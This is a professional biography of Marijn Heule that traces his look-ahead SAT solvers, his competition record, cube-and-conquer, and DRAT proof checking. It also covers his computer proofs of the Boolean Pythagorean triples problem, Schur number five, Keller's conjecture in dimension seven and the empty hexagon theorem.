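# Marijn Heule: a professional biography, from SAT solving at Delft to automated reasoning at Carnegie Mellon

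## Training at Delft and the solvers that won competitions, 1997 to 2012

Marijn Heule, born in Rijnsburg in the Netherlands in 1979, is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He is best known for settling three open problems in mathematics by computer. Two of them, the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem and Schur number five, are about dividing whole numbers into groups, and the third, Keller's conjecture, is about tiling seven-dimensional space. He uses SAT solvers, programs that solve one very simple kind of logical puzzle, and has worked on them since he was a student.

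SAT is short for satisfiability. A SAT problem, or formula, has variables that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions called clauses. Each clause joins variables or their negations with "or", and a solution has to make every clause true. The formula is satisfiable if a solution exists and unsatisfiable otherwise. In Quanta Magazine's *To Have Machines Make Math Proofs, Turn Them Into a Puzzle*, Heule compares a SAT problem to a very big sudoku in which every cell takes a zero or a one.

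For a summer school, Heule (2017), in *State-of-the-art SAT Solving*, turned a dress code into clauses. Let x mean "wears a tie" and y "wears a shirt". Wearing neither is impolite, which gives (x or y). Nobody should wear a tie without a shirt: (not x or y). Both together are too much: (not x or not y). One outfit passes, a shirt with no tie. Now suppose a stricter host adds that nobody may wear a shirt without a tie, (x or not y). The formula becomes

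(x or y), (x or not y), (not x or y), (not x or not y)

and no outfit passes. Two variables allow four combinations of values, and each clause excludes exactly one of them, so the four clauses together exclude everything.

Four combinations are easy to check, but each further variable doubles the number, and three hundred variables give roughly 10^90. The number of variables is still a poor guide to a formula's difficulty. In 2004 solvers could already handle industrial formulas with thousands and sometimes millions of variables, but Le Berre and Simon (2005) pointed out in *Fifty-Five Solvers in Vancouver* that it was possible to build a formula with three hundred that they could not solve. Solving SAT is worthwhile because many other problems can be translated into it, including timetables, checks on chip designs and combinatorial puzzles. Researchers call such a translation an encoding.

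### Delft, Leiden and the doctorate

Heule enrolled in computer science at Delft University of Technology in 1997 and finished the first-year programme in a year. From 1998 to 2001 he also studied theology at Leiden. The CV he put online while in Texas (Heule, 2018) still lists a basic reading knowledge of Latin, classical Greek and classical Hebrew. He received his master's degree from Delft in 2004, with an award for the best graduate student in his subject.

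Heule came to satisfiability late in that degree. He first worked with Leon Rothkrantz on which two-player board games a computer can solve, then did his final project under Hans van Maaren, whose course on satisfiability had drawn him into research. Van Maaren, whom Heule described to Quanta Magazine as "one of the founding fathers of the field", also supervised his doctorate. Heule defended his thesis on 25 March 2008 and received the doctorate cum laude. Cees Witteveen, the head of his group, was formally the promotor, with van Maaren as additional promotor. Armin Biere of Linz, later one of Heule's closest collaborators, sat on the committee.

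Heule's thesis was printed as *Tools and techniques for satisfiability solvers* (Heule, 2008); the Delft repository lists it as *SmArT solving*. It concerns the trade-off between solvers that make many quick choices and solvers that make fewer choices but spend more computation on each. By 2008 nearly everyone was building the first kind. Heule pursued the second, and most of the thesis is about reducing the computation each choice takes.

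### How a look-ahead solver chooses

Both kinds of solver use the same basic procedure, which dates from 1962. The program picks a variable, gives it a value, works out what follows, and tries the other value if it reaches a contradiction. It works out what follows mostly by unit propagation, the rule that when all but one part of a clause are false, the remaining part must be true. If x is false in the four-clause formula, for example, the clause (x or y) forces y to be true and (x or not y) forces it to be false, which is a contradiction.

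The order in which the program picks variables matters enormously, because a bad choice near the top of the search doubles the work beneath it. Heule's solvers, all of them versions of a program named march, choose by trial:

1. The solver selects a set of candidate variables, since trying all of them would cost too much.
2. It provisionally makes a candidate true, propagates, and measures how far the formula has shrunk. The usual measure is the number of clauses that have become shorter without yet being satisfied. It then undoes the trial and repeats it with the candidate false.
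3. If one of the two trials ends in a contradiction, the variable must have the other value. The solver fixes that value for good and has learned something without branching at all.
4. For the remaining candidates it multiplies the two measurements, and it branches on the variable with the highest product.

In his thesis, Heule works through a small example whose clauses, with the variables renamed, are (not a or c), (a or b or c), (a or not b or d), (a or not b or not d) and (b or not c or d). The measure is the number of new two-part clauses.

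| Variable | New two-part clauses if false | New two-part clauses if true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| b | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| c | contradiction | 1 | none |
| d | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Making c false forces a to be false, then b to be true, and then d to be both true and false, so c must be true. Of the other variables, b scores highest. The two counts add up to four for both a and b, but the product is higher for b because both of its branches shrink. A variable that greatly simplifies one branch but barely changes the other leaves the solver with one large problem to search. In larger formulas, look-ahead solvers also weight new clauses by length, generally counting each about five times as heavily as one that is one part longer, because short clauses are closer to forcing a variable's value.

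This procedure never branches on the four-clause formula. The trial with x false fails, so the solver sets x to true. Propagation then requires y to be both true and false, so the solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable.

A conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) solver concentrates on analysing wrong choices after it makes them. It picks each variable with little computation, favouring those involved in recent contradictions. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the earlier choices that caused it and records the result as a new clause. On the four-clause formula, it would set x to false, reach the contradiction, and learn the one-part clause (x). That clause forces x to be true, which leads to the second contradiction with no choices left to undo.

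The two methods look similar on small problems but differ on long searches. In his thesis, Heule gives the example of a solver that reaches a contradiction after seven choices, four of which had nothing to do with it. The new clause lets the solver drop five choices at once and resume from the second. It also prevents the solver from repeating the combination that caused the contradiction anywhere else in the search.

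Much of the difficulty in combining look-ahead with CDCL is bookkeeping. In MiniSat, the leading CDCL solver of the time, propagation took about 80 per cent of the running time. To reduce that time, CDCL solvers watch only two parts of each clause and ignore the rest until one of the two becomes false. They therefore do not track how many clauses have shrunk, which a look-ahead solver needs to know. Heule classed CDCL programs as brute-force solvers because they spend so little of their time on reasoning, and he predicted that their data structures might hold the field back. CDCL nonetheless remained the basis of most leading solvers.

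### What each version added

Heule wrote the first successful version, march_eq (2004), with his fellow students Joris van Zwieten and Mark Dufour. The "eq" stands for equivalence reasoning. In the example, the clauses (x or not y) and (not x or y) together mean that x and y have the same value, and the other two clauses together mean that they differ. A solver that detects this finds the contradiction immediately. Such equivalences can make up a substantial part of formulas that come from structured problems, and according to an abstract in the TU Delft repository, a solver that does not detect them cannot solve large instances of one well-known family. march_eq also stored the formula more compactly and shared work between trials with common consequences, so each look-ahead required less computation.

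Look-ahead solvers have an optional second stage. If a trial produces many short clauses, a contradiction is probably near, and the program looks one level further. Doing this too often wastes time, and earlier solvers limited it with a fixed threshold that suited random formulas but could be wrong for others. In the next version, march_dl (2005), Heule and van Maaren let the program adjust the threshold as it ran, and the thesis has a chapter on the improved rule. The 2007 version, march_ks, added "distribution jumping", which changes the order in which the solver visits the branches of its search tree so that those more likely to contain solutions come sooner.

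Heule's UnitMarch solver worked less well. It is an incomplete solver, which means it can find a solution but cannot prove that none exists. It ran 32 or 64 searches in parallel on a single processor, one for each bit of a processor word. In the abstract of *SmArT solving*, Heule concedes that it was not yet competitive on structured problems.

### The medals

Most of march's reputation came from the SAT Competition, which has run alongside the field's research conference since 2002. In these years its organisers sorted formulas into three categories. Industrial formulas (renamed "application" in 2009) come from uses such as hardware checking and can be huge. Crafted formulas are often small, and people design them to be difficult or to have an unusual structure. Random formulas consist of randomly generated clauses of equal length. Each category had separate rankings for satisfiable formulas,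 unsatisfiable formulas and both together.

The table gives the results that Heule lists in his CV, corrected in one place from the winners' table of the SAT Competition.

| Year | Version | Random formulas | Crafted formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | march_eq | none | First on all; first on unsatisfiable (CV: satisfiable) |
| 2005 | march_dl | Silver on all; silver on unsatisfiable | Silver on satisfiable; bronze on all; bronze on unsatisfiable |
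| 2007 | march_ks | Gold on unsatisfiable; silver on all | Gold on satisfiable |
| 2009 | march_hi | Gold on unsatisfiable; silver on all | none |
| 2011 | march_rw | Gold on unsatisfiable, by processor time; gold on unsatisfiable, by elapsed time | none |

That makes two first places, five gold medals, five silver and two bronze. The one error concerns the 2004 contest. Le Berre and Simon, who ran it, name march_eq as the winner on unsatisfiable crafted formulas, while Satzoo, a CDCL solver, won on satisfiable ones. This is almost certainly correct, because by their figures all ten crafted formulas that march_eq solved in the final round were unsatisfiable. The error already appears in the CV at the back of the thesis and does not change the number of wins.

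Under the SAT Competition's published rules for 2011, sequential and parallel solvers competed in a single contest, and the organisers ranked them twice, once by processor time and once by wall-clock time. Heule's CV lists his two golds from that year as "seq." and "parallel", which could be mistaken for separate events. He also shared in a bronze medal that the CV omits, won on satisfiable random formulas by EagleUP, an incomplete solver that he described with Oliver Gableske in a 2011 workshop paper.

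None of the medals on the list is industrial, and march was far from winning one. *The SAT 2009 competition results* (Le Berre, Roussel and colleagues, 2009) reports that march_hi solved 21 application formulas in the first round, while the best solver solved 164. March_hi did much better on unsatisfiable random formulas, solving all 100 that any entrant solved. Another version of march came second with 98, and the best program from any other group solved 91. CDCL solvers could solve very few of these formulas. Five years earlier, on a series of random formulas with 400 variables, Satzoo had taken 2,500 seconds and march 18.

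The medals are good evidence that Heule had built the best program in the world for one kind of formula, but weaker evidence of anything broader. His thesis emphasised the 2007 gold for satisfiable crafted formulas, a field CDCL solvers otherwise dominated, and he took it as a sign that look-ahead could compete more widely. But when the organisers ran march_ks again on the crafted formulas of 2009, it solved 61, and the leader solved 131. The scoring may also have helped Heule's solvers in the earlier years. In 2005 and 2007 a solver earned extra credit for formulas that few others could solve, which favoured specialised solvers, and the organisers wondered whether this credit carried too much weight. They put several replacements to a vote for 2009. Heule proposed a penalty for failing on an entire family of formulas, which would have rewarded breadth. His proposal got four votes, while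 a simple count of solved formulas, with time as the tie-breaker, got nine.

There were also few competitors. In 2009 the organisers awarded no bronze in either of the random rankings where march_hi won a medal. From 2013 the competition no longer had a track for unsatisfiable random formulas, because too few solvers entered.

A more serious gap was that solvers gave nothing to check when they reported that a formula was unsatisfiable. For a satisfiable formula, a solver gives the values, which a simple program can check. According to a warning on the SAT Competition's results site, *SAT 2009 Competition* (2009), the only test of an "unsatisfiable" answer was that no other solver had found a solution, and the organisers did not regard it as reliable. All but one of Heule's golds were for "unsatisfiable" answers. Nobody could have shown that these answers were right, though nothing suggests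 that any of them was wrong. Heule is now one of the organisers. According to *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025), an unsatisfiable result now counts only if the solver supplies a proof that a separate program can check in time.

### The Handbook and the postdoctoral years

Heule stayed at Delft as a postdoctoral researcher from April 2008 to April 2012. He spent October to December 2009 in Sydney with Toby Walsh at NICTA, an Australian research institute, and April to October 2011 in Linz with Biere.

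Heule edited the *Handbook of Satisfiability* with these two and van Maaren, and IOS Press published it in 2009. According to his thesis, he began as its production editor; he ended as one of its four editors. The book collects surveys by specialists on algorithms, encodings, hard formulas, industrial applications and extensions of SAT such as quantified Boolean formulas, in which "for all" and "there exists" can apply to the variables. Heule and van Maaren wrote the thirty-page chapter on look-ahead solvers. A second edition followed in 2021. Quanta Magazine describes the Handbook as a definitive 1,500-page textbook that Heule and van Maaren co-authored, which understates the role of the other editors and the many contributors. From 2005 to 2012 Heule was also production editor of the *Journal on Satisfiability, Boolean Modeling and Computation*, which he had helped to set up.

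His research broadened in these years. He published several papers with Biere and Matti Järvisalo on simplifying formulas before and during the search, and worked directly on CDCL solvers with two Delft students, Peter van der Tak and Antonio Ramos. In 2010 he won StaMinA, a contest in reconstructing state machines from examples of their behaviour. He and Sicco Verwer had been devising SAT encodings for this task. In 2011 he published a new use of look-ahead with Biere, Oliver Kullmann and his former student Siert Wieringa. Their method, cube-and-conquer, splits one hard formula into many easier ones for CDCL solvers to finish.

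In 2012 he moved to the University of Texas at Austin as a research scientist, and in 2017 he became a research assistant professor there. His 2018 CV lists one course taught at Austin, on practical SAT solving, in spring 2013.

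## Large proofs and proof checking at the University of Texas, 2012 to 2019

Heule stayed in Austin for seven years, until he left for Carnegie Mellon in 2019. On his Texas homepage, he named two challenges he was working on: making SAT solvers use very large computers well, and validating their answers. His CV lists three grants from the US National Science Foundation, worth $1.4 million in total, among others. It also lists almost $1.6 million from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that he and Işıl Dillig shared for work on the security of Java programs.

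### Cube-and-conquer

Heule's answer to the first challenge was cube-and-conquer, which grew out of an observation Oliver Kullmann of Swansea University made while computing van der Waerden numbers. One such number is the smallest n for which any division of the numbers 1 to n into two parts puts three evenly spaced numbers in the first part or fifteen in the second. Kullmann noticed that letting a look-ahead solver make the first choices and a CDCL solver do the rest was faster than using either solver alone. For this number, which is 218, a look-ahead solver took about 20 hours and the combination about four, on a single processor core. On one variant of the problem, a CDCL solver took 53 days and the combination 40 hours.

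Heule, Kullmann and colleagues, in *Cube and Conquer*, made this into a general method in 2011; the other two authors were Siert Wieringa and Armin Biere. It works like this:

1. A look-ahead solver chooses a variable by trial and splits the formula in two, with the variable true in one half and false in the other. It does the same in each half, so that the choices form a tree.
2. On each branch it stops once the remaining formula looks easy enough for a CDCL solver. The choices made on the way there form a "cube", a list of assumptions joined by "and". Where look-ahead itself reaches a contradiction, the branch is already finished.
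3. A CDCL solver takes the original formula, adds the assumptions of one cube, and solves the result.
4. If some cube has a solution, the original formula has one too. If none does, the formula is unsatisfiable, because the cubes and the finished branches together cover every possibility.

A lot depends on when the look-ahead solver stops. The early experiments compared stopping after a fixed number of choices with stopping once a fixed number of variables had values, whether by choice or by propagation. The second rule was far better because the pieces it produced varied much less in difficulty.

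The method suits hard combinatorial problems because they usually have no short refutation at the start. A CDCL solver, which makes quick choices, does poorly at that stage, and look-ahead is better at finding the few variables that simplify the whole problem. After enough splits, the subproblems have short refutations, and CDCL is faster because look-ahead's careful choices take more time than they save.

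Splitting a problem into cubes helps even on a single core. In *Schur Number Five*, Heule (2017) timed one subproblem with different numbers of cubes. With only a handful, the total time was longer than with CDCL alone, because some cubes were about as hard as the whole subproblem. With more cubes, the total fell well below CDCL's. It was lowest at around 10,000 cubes, then rose again as splitting took most of the time.

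The cubes are also independent, so thousands of processors can work on them without communicating. Alternatively, one CDCL solver can go through many cubes in turn and keep the clauses it learns. For example, if it refutes the cube in which x2, x5, x7 and x8 are true but needs only x2 and x8 to do so, it adds the clause (not x2 or not x8), which immediately rules out every other cube that makes both true.

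Biere's solver Treengeling uses cube-and-conquer, and in 2016 it won the parallel track of the SAT Competition by solving 315 of 500 formulas, against 302 for the runner-up. In *SAT Competition 2016*, Balyo, Heule and Järvisalo (2017) thought memory was probably a factor. Several parallel solvers ran out of memory, while cube-and-conquer solvers share few clauses between processors and need less of it.

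### Why "unsatisfiable" needs a proof

A solution is easy to check, but a solver reports that no solution exists only after a search that may take billions of steps, and a programming error affecting any of them could make the report wrong. Solvers were also becoming more complicated, which made errors more likely. Heule wanted the solver to write a proof as it searched, so that a separate, much simpler program could check the answer.

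He worked on clausal proofs, which go back to the solver BerkMin in 2003. Heule and Biere explain in *Satisfiability Solvers* that a clausal proof is a list of clauses ending with the empty clause, which has no parts and so can never be true. A checker goes through the list in order. For each clause, it assumes that every part is false and applies unit propagation to the formula and the clauses it has already accepted. If this leads to a contradiction, the clause must hold in every solution, and the checker accepts it.

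The four-clause formula from Heule's dress-code example,

(x or y), (x or not y), (not x or y), (not x or not y)

has a proof of two lines: the clause (x), then the empty clause. To check the first line, the program assumes that x is false, which as before forces y to be both true and false, so (x) follows. For the second line there is nothing to assume. The accepted clause makes x true, and the last two clauses of the formula then force y both ways as well. The program has reached a contradiction without assuming anything, and the formula has no solution. In the file format that solvers use, with 1 standing for x and 0 ending each line, the whole proof reads "1 0" and then "0".

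CDCL solvers can produce such proofs with little extra work. The clauses they learn after a dead end pass this test, so the solver only has to write each one down. The older alternative, a resolution proof, also lists the earlier clauses from which each new clause follows. That makes checking faster, but the files are much larger and few solvers could write them.

Without this information, the checker has to find the relevant clauses itself, among a growing number of them. Solvers have the same problem and regularly delete learned clauses to limit it. Heule worked on a remedy with Warren Hunt, a colleague at Texas, and Nathan Wetzler, a doctoral student they supervised together, who finished in 2015. They had the solver record each deletion in the proof so that the checker could delete the same clauses. Their paper *Bridging the Gap Between Easy Generation and Efficient Verification of Unsatisfiability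 Proofs* reports that this reduced checking time by an order of magnitude on medium-to-hard formulas.

### DRAT and DRAT-trim

Some techniques that make solvers fast remove solutions. For instance, if a puzzle's solutions come in mirror-image pairs, a solver can add a clause that rules out one of each pair and search half the space. The clause does not follow from the formula, so the test above would reject it. Adding it is still harmless, because a formula that had a solution before will still have one.

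The DRAT ("deletion resolution asymmetric tautology") format accepts clauses of this kind. Its underlying rule comes from work by Matti Järvisalo, Heule and Biere in 2012. For example, suppose a formula consists of the single clause (a or b), and the solver adds (not a or not b), which excludes the solution where both are true.

The checker picks one part of the new clause, "not a", and looks for every clause that contains its opposite, a. The only one is (a or b). The checker assumes that the new clause is false, which makes a and b true, and that the rest of the old clause is also false, which makes b false. This is a contradiction, so it accepts the new clause. This works because any solution that violates the new clause can be repaired by switching a to false. The switch can only break clauses that contain a, and the test guarantees that each of them has another true part.

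The same rule lets a solver introduce new variables as abbreviations, which can make a proof shorter. By 2016 DRAT could express every technique in the leading solvers, though proofs for some techniques, including symmetry breaking, were tricky to write.

In *DRAT-trim* (2014), Wetzler, Heule and Hunt presented the program of that name, which checks these proofs. It reads a formula and a proof, and by default works backwards from the empty clause, marking the clauses that produce the final contradiction, then the clauses on which those depend, and so on. It checks only the marked clauses, so it can skip much of what the solver learned but didn't need. According to its web page, *DRAT-trim*, the program can also output the shortened proof, or the part of the original formula that the contradiction needs. In the abstract for a talk at Texas (ACL2 Seminar, *DRAT-trim*, 2014), Wetzler wrote that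 checking a proof takes about as long as the solver took.

Heule was an organiser of the SAT Competition in 2013, 2014 and 2016. The rules of the SAT Competition (2013) required proof logging only in the sequential tracks for unsatisfiable formulas, although Heule writes on his homepage that it has been mandatory in the competition since that year. A solver in those tracks got credit for a formula only if the organisers' checker accepted its proof, but a rejected proof did not disqualify the solver. DRAT became the only accepted format a year later, according to the SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2014). In 2016 the organisers required DRAT proofs in the main track and accepted claims of unsatisfiability without proof in the others.

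Even so, the rule changed what solvers could do. Heule and Biere report that in the following competitions about half the entrants, including the strongest, could write clausal proofs. The rule also kept some good solvers out of the new tracks. One 2016 entrant benefited greatly from symmetry breaking but produced no proofs, so it entered only the unrestricted track, which it won by a wide margin. Look-ahead solvers rarely wrote proofs either, so Heule's own march, in the form that won its medals for unsatisfiable formulas, could not have entered the new tracks.

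### The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem

Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of two of them add up to the square of the third, as with 3, 4 and 5. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether one can divide all the whole numbers from 1 upwards into two parts so that neither part contains a triple. The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100 for the answer. Joshua Cooper and Ralph Overstreet had the best partial result, a division of the numbers up to 7664.

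Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, showed that the answer is no. A division exists for the numbers up to 7824 but not up to 7825, so none exists for any longer list. Victor Marek was at the University of Kentucky. Heule developed the framework and did all the programming and the experiments.

The encoding gives each number a variable, which is true if the number goes into the first part and false if it goes into the second. Each triple gives two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5 they are (x3 or x4 or x5), which keeps the three from all being in the second part, and (not x3 or not x4 or not x5), which keeps them from all being in the first.

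Heule then made the formula smaller. If a number occurs in only one triple, that triple can be removed, because the number can always be put in a different part from one of the other two. Removing such triples often leaves other numbers with only one, so the program repeats the step until no such triples remain. For 7825, this reduced the number of variables from 6,494 to 3,745. The two parts are also interchangeable, so Heule could fix one number in the first part without affecting whether a solution exists. He chose 2520, which occurs in the most triples.

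A version of march split the result into exactly one million subproblems, which took about 1,000 seconds on one core. It stopped on each branch when the formula had about 3,000 two-part clauses, and the resulting cubes had between 12 and 49 assumptions each. The solver then split every subproblem again, producing billions of smaller cubes in total, and the CDCL solver Glucose worked through them. This took about two days on 800 cores of the Stampede supercomputer in Texas, or roughly 35,000 hours of processor time, more than 60 per cent of which was spent on splitting. Heule had estimated about 300,000 hours with march's default settings, and he reduced this by manually adjusting how look-ahead weighs the clauses it shortens.

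One can see quite easily why 7825 is the breaking point. In every valid division of the numbers up to 7824, once 2520 is fixed, 5180 and 5865 are both in the first part, while 625 and 7800 are both in the second. But

5180² + 5865² = 7825² and 625² + 7800² = 7825²

so 7825 can go into neither. What has no short explanation is why those four numbers have nowhere else to go. The paper describes solver proofs, from a human point of view, as "a giant heap of random information", and leaves open whether a readable proof exists.

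The DRAT proof came to almost 200 terabytes, and Heule generated and checked all of it. Its three parts justify the changes to the original formula, refute each of the million cubes, and show that the cubes cover every case. The compressed proof was still 14 terabytes, too large to share, so the team published the cubes instead, in a 68-gigabyte file. Anyone could use that file to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 processor hours and check it in another 16,000.

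The proof became famous for its size. Heule's CV lists several dozen news items from 2016, in outlets ranging from *Nature* to the *Daily Mail*. He gave talks about the proof under the title "Everything's Bigger in Texas", and the paper won a best-paper award.

### Schur number five

The next proof, on Schur numbers, was about ten times as large. A Schur number is the largest n for which the numbers 1 to n can be coloured with a given number of colours without two numbers and their sum all sharing a colour. The two numbers may be the same. With two colours the limit is four. If 1 is red, 2 must be blue, because 1 + 1 = 2. Then 4 must be red, because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue, because 1 + 3 = 4. Now 5 cannot be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue, because 2 + 3 = 5.

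The limit is 13 for three colours and 44 for four, which Golomb and Baumert computed in 1965. For five colours, Exoo reached 160 in 1994, but nobody knew whether one could go further until Heule, working alone this time, proved that 161 is impossible.

He again had to change how look-ahead measures progress. Most clauses in the formula forbid a sum whose numbers all have the same colour, and the usual measure counted mostly those. Giving more weight to the clauses that require every number to have a colour reduced the estimated processor time from many decades to the 14 years that the computation took. With 2,400 copies of the solver working in parallel on some ten million subproblems, the computation finished in less than three days.

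The compressed proof takes up more than two petabytes, or two thousand terabytes. For this proof, Heule also used a checker whose correctness had been proved by machine in the theorem-proving system ACL2. Such checkers had been too slow for large proofs, but Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues had recently solved this problem in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* with LRAT, a format that adds hints to DRAT so that the checker no longer has to search for the clauses it needs. DRAT-trim supplied the hints, and the verified checker confirmed every step, so DRAT-trim itself did not have to be trusted.

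Heule concluded that any result from a SAT solver can now be validated in this way "with reasonable overhead". But in this case, producing the proof with hints took 20.5 processor years and checking it took 15.6, compared with 14 to solve the problem.

The sixth Schur number, for six colours, is still unknown, and Heule suspected that it might be beyond any computation. From 2000, the best known colouring covered the numbers 1 to 536, until *A new lower bound for the sixth Schur number* (2026) extended it to 537.

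### What is left to trust

A checked proof shows that a particular list of clauses has no solution, but not that the list correctly expresses the mathematical question. In both projects, Heule left that second check to human readers. The program that wrote the triples formula is 19 lines of C, and the one for Schur number five is about a dozen. If the triples program left out a triple, the formula would only become easier to satisfy, so its unsatisfiability would still settle the question. An extra clause for three numbers that are not a triple could invalidate the result, but the program is short enough to rule that out by reading it.

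Trusting a proof also means trusting its checker. The 2016 result relied on DRAT-trim, an ordinary C program that is much simpler than a solver but could still have bugs. The ACL2 checker removes most of that concern, but it still requires trust in ACL2 itself and a few standard tools. For example, Heule used the Unix program diff to confirm that the checker had read the same formula he had given it.

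One can also prove the encoding correct. Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, does this in Lean, a proof assistant in which people write mathematical proofs for a machine to check. If the encoding is wrong, the Lean proof fails. Readers still have to trust Lean, including its compiler, and check that the theorem is the one they wanted. Szeider used this method for five problems, including two van der Waerden numbers, but not for the Pythagorean triples.

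He also found that the link to the 68-gigabyte file of cubes was dead in August 2026. Anyone without a copy who wants to check the triples proof must also redo the splitting, the part of the original computation that took the most computing time.

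## Work at Carnegie Mellon and Amazon since 2019

Heule joined Carnegie Mellon's Computer Science Department as an associate professor in August 2019. *From Proof to Program*, a 2026 university article by Johndrow, gives him the same rank, and there is no sign of a later promotion. Amazon calls him a "professor", but probably in the general sense. He is also one of three faculty members listed on the *People* page of the Hoskinson Center for Formal Mathematics. The others are its director, Jeremy Avigad, who works on putting mathematics into the proof assistant Lean, and Sean Welleck, who studies mathematical reasoning in language models. Heule and Avigad taught Logic and Mechanized Reasoning together in spring 2024.

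### Keller's conjecture

Heule's first big result at Carnegie Mellon began with a problem that his colleague John Mackey had worked on years earlier. In 1930 the German mathematician Eduard Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that whenever equal cubes fill a space of any dimension without gaps or overlaps, at least two of them share a complete face. In the plane this means that any tiling by equal squares has two squares that share a whole edge, which is easy to prove. According to Spice (2020), in *CMU Scientists Solve 90-Year-Old Geometry Problem*, mathematicians had proved the conjecture up to dimension six by 1940 and disproved it from dimension ten upwards in 1990. In 2002 Mackey disproved it in dimension eight, and therefore also in nine, which left only dimension seven unresolved.

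Mackey, a teaching professor at Carnegie Mellon, had worked on the problem since he was a student and thought Heule's methods might solve it. Joshua Brakensiek, then an undergraduate, and David Narváez, a visiting doctoral student from the Rochester Institute of Technology, joined them.

Computer searches for a counterexample look at tilings that repeat every two cube widths in each direction. In the simplest version, the cubes sit at multiples of half a width, so seven digits from 0 to 3 give a cube's position. Two cubes are compatible if their digits differ by exactly two in some direction, which keeps them from overlapping, and also differ in another direction, which keeps them from sharing a face. The positions and their compatible pairs make up a Keller graph. Filling the repeating block takes 2^7 = 128 cubes, so a set of 128 positions all compatible with one another (a clique) would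 disprove the conjecture. There are 16,384 positions, and the number of ways to choose 128 of them has 324 digits.

To prove the conjecture, the team had to rule out such a clique in three larger graphs, where the steps are a third, a quarter and a sixth of a cube's width. Their encoding divides the repeating block in half in each of the seven directions, which gives 128 parts. Two cubes that start in the same part must overlap, so a clique of 128 has exactly one cube starting in each part, and the formula only has to record where in its part each cube starts.

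Many of the remaining arrangements were mirror images of one another. The team ruled out these copies, which reduced the search to about a billion configurations. The programming took four months, but 40 computers then took only 30 minutes to find that no clique exists, so the conjecture is true in dimension seven. The Pythagorean triples problem, by contrast, had required a short program and a long computation.

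The machine-checked proof includes the symmetry argument, which Narváez contributed. Heule told Spice that no part of the proof relied on manual effort. This is true of the search, but the step from tilings to graphs relies on earlier mathematics that people had proved by hand.

He also told Spice that he wanted to try the Collatz conjecture, though he called it a long shot. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even, and triples it and adds one when it is odd. In 2021, he, Emre Yolcu and Scott Aaronson published a paper in which they proved some weaker statements but not the conjecture. He had more success on a different problem in 2023, when he and Bernardo Subercaseaux, a doctoral student, showed that 15 numbers are needed to fill an infinite square grid so that two copies of any number k are always more than k steps apart.

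### The empty hexagon

In June 2023 Heule met Manfred Scheucher, a mathematician at the Technical University of Berlin, at a seminar on SAT encodings. Scheucher's group had tried for years to write a geometry problem as a formula that a solver could handle.

Heule and Scheucher (2024), in *Happy Ending*, proved that any 30 points in the plane, no three of them on a line, include the corners of an empty convex hexagon, meaning one with no other point of the set inside. In the 1930s Esther Klein had shown that any five such points include the corners of a convex quadrilateral. Paul Erdős asked whether a large enough set must also contain an empty convex polygon of a given size. Ten is the smallest number of points that guarantees an empty pentagon, and Joseph Horton proved in 1983 that no number guarantees an empty heptagon. Two mathematicians independently showed in the 2000s that some number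 is enough for a hexagon. Before Heule and Scheucher's proof, the best upper bound on that number was 1,717, and the largest known set without an empty hexagon had 29 points.

Their formula describes the points by their relative positions instead of their coordinates. They number the points from left to right, and for every three points a, b and c in that order, a variable is true if c lies above the line through a and b and false if it lies below. Thirty points give 4,060 of these orientation variables. Further clauses rule out geometrically impossible combinations. For example, if c is above the line ab and d is above the line ac, then d must be above the line ab. Some impossible arrangements still satisfy these clauses, but that doesn't weaken the proof, just as leaving out a triple wouldn't have weakened the proof in the Pythagorean problem.

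The orientations also determine whether a triangle is empty. Suppose c is above the line ab, and a point i lies between a and b from left to right. Then i is inside the triangle abc exactly when it is above the line ab and below the line ac.

The next step could be to write one clause for every six points, stating that at least one of the 20 triangles they form has a point inside. A solver can't use a 20-part clause until it has settled nearly all its parts, and Heule and Scheucher estimated that this version would take 1,000 years of processor time.

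Heule suggested listing every shape a hexagon can have. For each six points there are 16, depending on which of the four middle points lie above the line from the leftmost point to the rightmost. If all four lie above it, the clause is

(abc or bcd or cde or def or not E)

where abc is the orientation variable for a, b and c, and so on, and E means that the triangle ace is empty. If the first four parts are false, the points form a convex arch, and the clause immediately forces the triangle to contain a point. The formula became five times as long but easier to solve. Heule and Scheucher measured the effect on one randomly chosen subproblem:

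| Encoding | Clauses | Contradictions reached | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clause for every six points | 1,171,942 | 1,082,569 | 243 |
| Every hexagon shape listed | 5,823,078 | 228,838 | 136 |
| With abbreviations | 667,005 | 211,272 | 45 |
| With minor savings | 436,047 | 234,755 | 39 |

The abbreviations are new variables for pieces that many hexagons share, such as four points that arch above a line. They shrink the formula without weakening it. In Amazon Science's *Amazon Scholar solves century-old problem with automated reasoning*, Heule says that one first has to "blow it up" to end up with a much smaller formula. Heule and two co-authors had published a program in 2023 that finds such variables automatically, but it was extremely slow on this problem, and choosing the variables by hand worked better.

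The clause above mentions only one triangle, an idea that came from the solver's simplification of the formula. The lines ac, ce and ae cut the hexagon abcdef into an inner triangle and three outer ones. Heule's first version checked all four. While simplifying the formula, the solver deleted some of the conditions on the outer triangles, mostly where few points lay between a triangle's left and right ends. Heule noticed this, and he and Scheucher worked out the reason. If the outer triangle abc contains points, replacing b with the one closest to the line ac makes the outer triangle empty and the hexagon smaller but still convex. If the inner triangle is empty, doing the same in the other two outer triangles makes the whole hexagon empty. An empty inner triangle is therefore enough, so they dropped all the conditions on the outer triangles, including the many that the solver had not deleted.

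They also had to split the problem by hand. On an easier related problem, they tried march, the look-ahead program that had split Schur number five, but its pieces were so uneven that they expected solving them all to take ten times as long as solving the problem whole. Splitting on triples of neighbouring points instead reduced the time for that problem from an expected 1,000 processor hours to 231. The same method split the hexagon problem into 312,418 subproblems, which took just under 200 seconds each on average and 17,300 processor hours in total, or about two years of processor time. The proof was 180 terabytes.

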